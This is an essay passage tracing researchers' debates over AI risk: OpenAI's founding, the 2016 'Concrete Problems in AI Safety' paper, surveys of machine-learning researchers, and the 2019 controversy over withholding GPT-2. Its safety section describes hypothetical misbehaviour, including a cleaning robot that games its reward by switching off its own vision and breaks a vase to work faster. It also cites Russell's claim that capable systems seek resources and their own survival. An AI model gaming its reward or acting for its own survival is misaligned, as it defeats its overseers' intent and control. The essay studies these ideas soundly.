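That answers Etzioni, but the objection is harder to dismiss when it concerns public attention, which is limited. A newspaper that runs a story about killer robots may leave out one about the job losses and manipulative advertising that worried Bengio more. The warnings took little money from other causes in 2015. Alexander observed that the boxer Floyd Mayweather had just earned ten times as much from one fight as anyone had ever spent on AI risk. He had no comparable figure for attention. However, only two of the 74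 survey answers about misunderstandings were that people underestimate systemic social risks. Most of the researchers seem to have thought the worriers were wrong about AI, and few volunteered that the worriers were focused on the wrong harm.

### OpenAI's launch

In December 2015 Musk and the investor Sam Altman helped to found OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists its founding among the events that brought AI safety closer to the mainstream that year. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said it would encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. It also acknowledged that human-level AI could do great damage if people built or used it incorrectly. In January 2016 its research team held an AMA on r/MachineLearning.

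People worried about superintelligence objected to OpenAI's openness. Within a week of OpenAI's launch, Alexander (2015), in *Should AI Be Open?*, described H. G. Wells's 1914 novel about atomic bombs small enough to carry in a handbag, and asked readers to imagine the elites of the following years preparing for them. If a design is that dangerous, publishing it makes it available to even the most careless person who can read it. Openness does stop a single company or government from keeping a powerful technology to itself, which reduces one kind of misuse risk, but it does not make a system pursue the right goals, and it may leave less time to work out how to do so.

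Practitioners' objections suggest that they would have found a serious laboratory's openness less odd than its talking about superintelligence at all. Someone who thought AGI was decades off would have seen sharing papers and code as ordinary good practice, since nothing in them yet could help a careless reader end the world.

### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

Alexander noticed in 2015 that sceptics and believers wanted much the same thing in practice. Both thought that a few bright people should look into the problem but that nobody should panic or ban research. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, found this encouraging. The agreement left open what those few people should do.

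One answer came in June 2016 from researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, by which they meant harmful and unexpected results from a system that somebody had designed for another purpose. They described five problems and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
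- Reward hacking: a robot that earns its reward when it sees no mess switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and it can't ask a person about every object.
- Safe exploration: it should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

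A programmer can subtract points for breaking the vase, but an office contains too many things like it for anyone to list. Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing the robot for any difference between the room's current state and its starting state. The robot would then try to prevent every change, including those that people make. A better method is to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

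"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considered limiting a robot's influence over its surroundings, using a standard measure of how much information its possible actions carry about what happens next. But a button that cuts power to a million homes counts for only one bit on this measure, because the robot can only press it or not press it. The paper's proposals were not solutions, but a graduate student could start work on them immediately.

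"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" probably appealed to practitioners largely because reward functions and distributional shift were already part of their vocabulary, and its examples did not require anyone to believe in superintelligence. The paper says that extreme scenarios can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", which is close to what the sceptics had been saying.

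Russell worried about the same underlying problem. In a passage that Muehlhauser quoted to LeCun, he considers a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect. Such a system will often push the other variables to extreme values, and if people care about one of them, the result may be terrible. The vase in Concrete Problems is an example of such a variable. A practitioner could work on this problem and still think Bostrom was wrong about everything else.

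The paper offered less to people mainly concerned with present harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the five problems with real cases to find aspects that such frameworks do not adequately address. In the original paper's cleaning robot example, the designer means well and everyone in the office wants roughly the same thing, but many systems in use affect people who had no say in the objective.

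### What the surveys found

Grace and colleagues had sent their survey to 1,634 people who published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of them (21%) replied. The invitation did not mention the subject, which should have made it harder for worried researchers to select themselves. Respondents had fewer citations and years in the field than non-respondents, though Grace and colleagues considered the differences small.

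The researchers were hopeful on the whole. They gave a median probability of 20% to an extremely good long-run outcome from machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 5% to an extremely bad one, "e.g., human extinction". Each median covers one of five outcomes separately, so together they add up to only 80%. People judge small probabilities poorly, so the 5% is better evidence that a typical respondent took the possibility seriously than of how likely it was.

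The answers about Russell's argument are more informative, because the respondents read an excerpt from it first. The excerpt included the point about neglected variables and the claim that a capable system will seek resources and its own survival. Seventy per cent said the argument pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, but 63% thought the problem less valuable to work on now than other problems in the field. If the same people answered both questions, at least 33% held both views. LeCun had taken this position in 2014, when he said that the problem was serious but there was plenty of time left, and it was evidently common.

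Respondents' timelines depended heavily on the question. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task within 45 years, but a 50% chance of machines being able to do every job only within 122 years, even though that should come no later. Respondents also expected AI to take about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, and AI systems did so within ten. These problems made "decades away" a poor basis for deciding how long to wait, even though it was a sincere estimate.

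These were published researchers, and nobody knows how many of them used r/MachineLearning. The one study from these years that included the forum is of little help. *Tweeting AI* (Manikonda, Dudley and Kambhampati, 2017) collected 21,420 posts by 5,382 users between November 2016 and March 2017, but pooled r/MachineLearning with r/artificial and r/datascience. It used a standard program to count emotional words and found the posts more positive than tweets about AI. Enthusiasm for a new software library would raise that score, so it doesn't measure opinions on extinction.

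The study's topic analysis is a little more useful. Data science careers were the largest topic, at 23.3% of posts, and no topic was specifically about risk. The study also found no downvotes on any post, which is hard to believe of any Reddit forum and probably reflects the data Reddit supplied.

Field (2025) asked about concern more directly in a later survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, which was emailed to 1,090 people and received 111 replies, mostly from academic researchers. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. About 9% worked on AI safety, but even if all of them agreed, roughly three quarters of the others did too. The low response rate is a bigger problem, since people who care about the subject are more likely to answer.

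The old objection also persisted, with 42% agreeing that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. The two figures add up to 119%, so at least 19% must have agreed with both statements. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI, or have thought that researchers should be concerned about a risk without yet worrying much about it.

Field also found that 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, although it is one of the main steps in Bostrom's argument. The least concerned respondents tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who aren't worried see no reason to read them. Kaufman had found the same unfamiliarity in 2017, three years after Bostrom's book came out.

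## The dispute over withholding GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 was a language model that OpenAI had trained only to predict the next word of a text from all the words before it. A user could type an opening, and GPT-2 would continue it one word at a time. OpenAI trained it on about 8 million web pages, collected by following links on Reddit that had earned at least three points from users' votes.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters (the usual measure of a model's size), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. It could write a page or more of coherent prose, usually after a few tries. About half its samples on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable, but it also made mistakes such as describing fires under water. The best-known sample was a news story about unicorns in the Andes that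 spoke perfect English.

OpenAI published only a much smaller version of GPT-2. It withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit who would do so first and to give the field time for discussion.

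In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it adopted a staged release plan. *GPT-2: 6-month follow-up* (2019) accompanied the third version, and *GPT-2: 1.5B release* (2019) accompanied the last.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% |
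| 5 November | 1,558 million | 100% |

OpenAI's earlier posts gave the first two sizes as 117 million and 345 million.

### Jokes and suspicion

Axios, in *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, described this as the first known case of a major research group citing safety as its reason for keeping AI work secret. OpenAI had promised openness at its founding, and one Twitter user mocked its name, telling its policy director, Jack Clark, that the company might as well call itself "AIGatekeeper or something". LeCun tweeted, in what he labelled a joke, that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked, "Should we stop making babies then?" The Next Web reprinted both tweets. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor and director of machine learning research at Nvidia, called the decision "Malicious BS", according to The Lowdown Blog's *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (2019).

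Many researchers thought OpenAI wanted publicity. Matt Gardner complained on Twitter that journalists had seen the large model before the announcement, while no researchers Gardner knew of had. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also remarked on the journalists' early access. The Next Web blamed OpenAI's email to reporters for the headlines about an AI too dangerous to release. Half of the email was about GPT-2 and half was about the ethics of releasing AI models in general, and reporters combined the two. OpenAI's representatives later explained that they hadn't been certain GPT-2 was safe, though they hadn't known it to be dangerous.

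Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University, thought the reaction had gone too far. In *OpenAI's GPT-2* he wrote that the word "Open", the media attention and the connection to Musk seemed "to brew a particular kind of hatred", which had spread to Twitter and Reddit. He wrote that some researchers saw OpenAI as a group that thought it would save the world, others as fear-mongers misled by the idea of an AI singularity, and others as a puppet of Musk's ego. As far as Lowe knew, Musk had left OpenAI's board. Lowe did not name a subreddit, so it is uncertain how much of the hostility came from r/MachineLearning.

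Lowe had been an intern at OpenAI in 2017 and knew some of the people involved. He conceded that publicity probably brought a non-profit more donations and that he could not prove their motives. He believed them largely because he knew them, which gave other people little reason to do the same. His main argument, which did not depend on motives, was that machine learning research would eventually produce something people could badly misuse, and that the field had no agreed way of deciding what to publish. He proposed a workshop at a major conference and a safety checklist for researchers to go through before releasing their work.

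Lowe was particularly disappointed by the sarcasm of prominent researchers. As a master's student he had been easily influenced by famous people in the field, and he expected newcomers to absorb the jokes without thinking much about them. He also tried to explain why a practitioner might find the affair ridiculous. He wrote that progress feels incremental from the inside and nothing works as it should. In late 2016 he had searched the output of his own dialogue system for a single sentence that made sense in context, and a little over two years later GPT-2's unicorn story shocked him.

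None of the misuses that OpenAI listed involved an AI system with its own goals. The dispute was about what people might do with a text generator and who should decide whether to publish it, so a researcher could oppose OpenAI's decision and still worry about superintelligence. Conversely, Etzioni had played down superintelligence in 2016, yet his institute used a staged release for its own text generator, Grover. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that he applauded OpenAI's wish for a gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Still, Lowe's description suggests that some of the hostility came from older irritation with talk of superintelligence.

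### Whether secrecy helped

Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, argued for releasing GPT-2 in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Governments have to restrict access to nuclear weapons because knowing about them does not protect anyone from fallout. He argued that deceptive technologies, in contrast, lose most of their power once people know what they can do. Stalin could have his enemies erased from photographs because few people knew that this was possible. Photoshop later made such edits easy enough for schoolchildren, but society coped because people knew that photographs could be altered.

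Photoshop is a good comparison for a fake news story, which a forewarned reader can check. It fits less well with Lowe's main worry, floods of automated comments, which he feared because people are strongly influenced by how many others seem to share a view. A reader who knows that some comments are fake still can't tell which ones, or how many real people agree. Each doctored photograph also takes someone time to make, whereas a text generator can produce thousands of comments with little further effort. LeCun's joke about babies leaves out this difference too. Lowe acknowledged that governments already paid people to write such comments, but a good enough model would let them produce far more, and would let people who couldn't afford to hire thousands of writers do the same.

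Zhang's argument also requires that the public hear about the technology, which is possible without the weights. He replied that only practitioners read OpenAI's blog, while things people build with open models reach a much wider audience. That was a reasonable point in February, but by the summer the programmer Adam King had used the smaller versions of GPT-2 to build TalktoTransformer.com, a website where anyone could try them. The staged release therefore provided some of the public education that Zhang wanted.

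Zhang also doubted that GPT-2 was good enough to be dangerous, and he saw no sample that a malicious person could use directly. In the unicorn story, the animals have one distinctive horn in the first sentence and four in the next, and a discovery presented as news turns out to be two centuries old. But a spam message or a fake comment may be only two sentences long, and a model can write two sentences without contradicting itself.

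His strongest argument was that withholding the model harmed research. Outsiders could not fully verify or replicate OpenAI's results, a complaint that VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI’s controversial model is a potential threat to society* also reported. Lowe thought OpenAI had met the field's usual standard. It had published hundreds of unselected samples and stated how many attempts each showcased sample had taken. It had also tested whether GPT-2 merely repeated its training data, and found that the model's samples overlapped with that data less than human text set aside for testing did. Zhang corrected his essay after Alec Radford of OpenAI told him he had linked to the wrong samples. The right ones were much closer in quality to the showcased samples. But nobody outside OpenAI could try the full model on their own prompts, which is usually how researchers discover what the original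 team missed.

Zhang accepted that a short delay might be sensible for an especially dangerous deceptive technology. If OpenAI thought GPT-2 was one, he wanted it to commit to a release date in the near future. OpenAI never set a date, but within nine months it had published everything except the training data and training code. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* responded to Zhang by questioning the common assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

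Jeremy Howard, who had helped to develop the methods behind such models, worked out how much protection the secrecy bought. His estimate, in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), went like this:

1. OpenAI had trained GPT-2's predecessor on eight graphics processors in a month. GPT-2 had ten times as many parameters, so it would need about 80 processors for a month.
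2. A rented server with eight processors cost $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month.
3. Ten such servers would cost about $53,000, and trial and error might double that to roughly $100,000.

A foreign government that wanted to sway an election could easily afford to reproduce GPT-2, and Howard thought such a government was the most likely culprit. A student or a small company could not, so withholding the weights would mostly stop people who were unlikely to do much harm, including some who might have built defences.

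Yet Howard did not know whether OpenAI should have published. He thought that releasing the model would bring misuse sooner, but that withholding it would mean fewer defences and less understanding. In computer security, someone who finds a flaw is expected to help others prepare before revealing the details, and he was reluctant to make surprise threats acceptable in AI. He guessed that replication would take at least a couple of months, giving everyone some time to prepare.

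### The replications

The first person to test this publicly was Connor Leahy, a student who had trained a model of the same size with free computing from Google. *The Hacker Learns to Trust* recounts that he announced he would release it on 1 July 2019 and invited people to change his mind. Clark and two other OpenAI researchers talked with him for an hour but did not persuade him. Buck Shlegeris of MIRI then convinced him that the precedent was more important than the model. Leahy now argued that somebody would one day build something truly dangerous, and that by then researchers should already be used to respecting one another's safety concerns.

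Leahy's copy was weaker than even the smallest version OpenAI had published, so withholding it protected nobody. One commenter fairly called the gesture purely symbolic, but Leahy was arguing for a norm, which people can practise on a harmless case.

In late August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had just finished or were finishing master's degrees at Brown University, published a full-size copy that worked. Neither had previous experience with language modelling. Google again provided the computing, which *OpenGPT-2*, written with colleagues, valued at about $50,000, close to Howard's figure before trial and error. On most of the standard tests they ran, their model scored about as well as the original.

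Gokaslan and Cohen concluded that a great many people could replicate GPT-2. By August this was probably true, but they had adapted code from Grover, which the Allen Institute and the University of Washington announced after GPT-2. Replicating GPT-2 in February would have been harder. OpenAI had also predicted that others would catch up, so the replication does not prove that withholding the model was a mistake. The delay lasted about six months, and its value depends on whether anyone used the time well.

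Several groups did cooperate. OpenAI reported in August that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that none had yet publicly released a full-size version. Hugging Face and the developers of Grover also held back their large models. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release was of little use for a model so easy to copy, but might set a precedent. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research into countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because such models were the best available tools for detecting text they had generated.

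Cohen's point was only partly right. In May OpenAI had published about 250,000 sample texts from each of the four model sizes, including the one it was withholding, at each of several settings, and researchers could train detectors on those. But they couldn't fine-tune the full model, meaning train it further on particular kinds of text, and test whether their detectors still recognized its output. OpenAI found that fine-tuning made detection less accurate.

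### What OpenAI learned

OpenAI presented its evidence in the posts that accompanied the releases and in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, a report it published in August 2019 and revised in November. By November it had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no strong evidence that anyone had done so. It had also seen useful applications, such as code completion.

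Hardly anyone outside OpenAI and its partners had a working full-size model until late August, so the lack of misuse before then does not show that the February fears about immediate publication were groundless. The following ten weeks are more informative, because Gokaslan and Cohen's copy was available to anyone. They are slight evidence that the full model was not an immediate danger. However, a competent disinformation campaign would try to leave no trace, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

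GPT-2 could be misused. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned it on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and it produced propaganda for each ideology. They did not show that the propaganda would persuade anyone, or that extremists were short of people to write it.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested how believable the text was. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had first picked out some of the better samples, as a disinformation team presumably would, so the 72% does not describe the model's unselected output. Finding an article credible also may not change a reader's opinions.

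A later Cornell survey gave the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, the half-size version 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. OpenAI took the small gap between the two largest as a reason to publish the full model. This was sensible once the half-size version was public, but a laboratory that compares each model only with the one before it could reach a dangerous model in small steps without ever finding a reason to stop.

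The detection results were discouraging for people who had hoped openness would produce good defences. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. Suppose it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website were machine-generated. It would flag 95 of those and 495 human posts, so more than four fifths of the flagged posts would be human-written. OpenAI estimated that a usable system would need at least 99.9% accuracy.

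On OpenAI's evidence, the original decision seems defensible, mainly because the delay was short and research could continue on the smaller versions. The evidence doesn't show that the delay prevented any harm. By November other groups had released larger models, and OpenAI said it was completing the staged release partly to give future developers one full example to study.

### The survey of 524 researchers

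Baobao Zhang, Markus Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers about safety and publication while OpenAI was still withholding the full model, and reported the results in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Between 16 September and 13 October 2019 they emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS (the former NIPS) or ICML, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities and had somewhat less influential publication records.

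Fifty-nine per cent agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review, meaning a serious discussion of the ethics of publishing beforehand. An institution can hold such a discussion and still release everything, so this result does not show majority support for what OpenAI did. While 84% thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% thought they must always share the trained model. Most respondents therefore accepted that withholding weights could sometimes be legitimate, though many may have wanted a very good reason. OpenAI was also among the companies they trusted most to develop AI in the public interest, along with DeepMind, Google and Microsoft. The hatred that Lowe saw online was evidently not typical of published researchers, or it had faded by the autumn.

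Of the researchers surveyed, 68% wanted the field to give AI safety research a higher priority, compared with 47% in the 2016 survey. The rise is hard to interpret because the definition had changed. The 2016 examples of safety research included work on long-term existential risks. The 2019 definition covered making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, which almost any engineer would favour. The researchers also rated value alignment, described in the survey as making AI systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values, as less important than the American public did.

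OpenAI decided on its own how to release GPT-2 in 2019. In 2026 it initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, October 2026). The executive order behind the government's framework calls it voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement.
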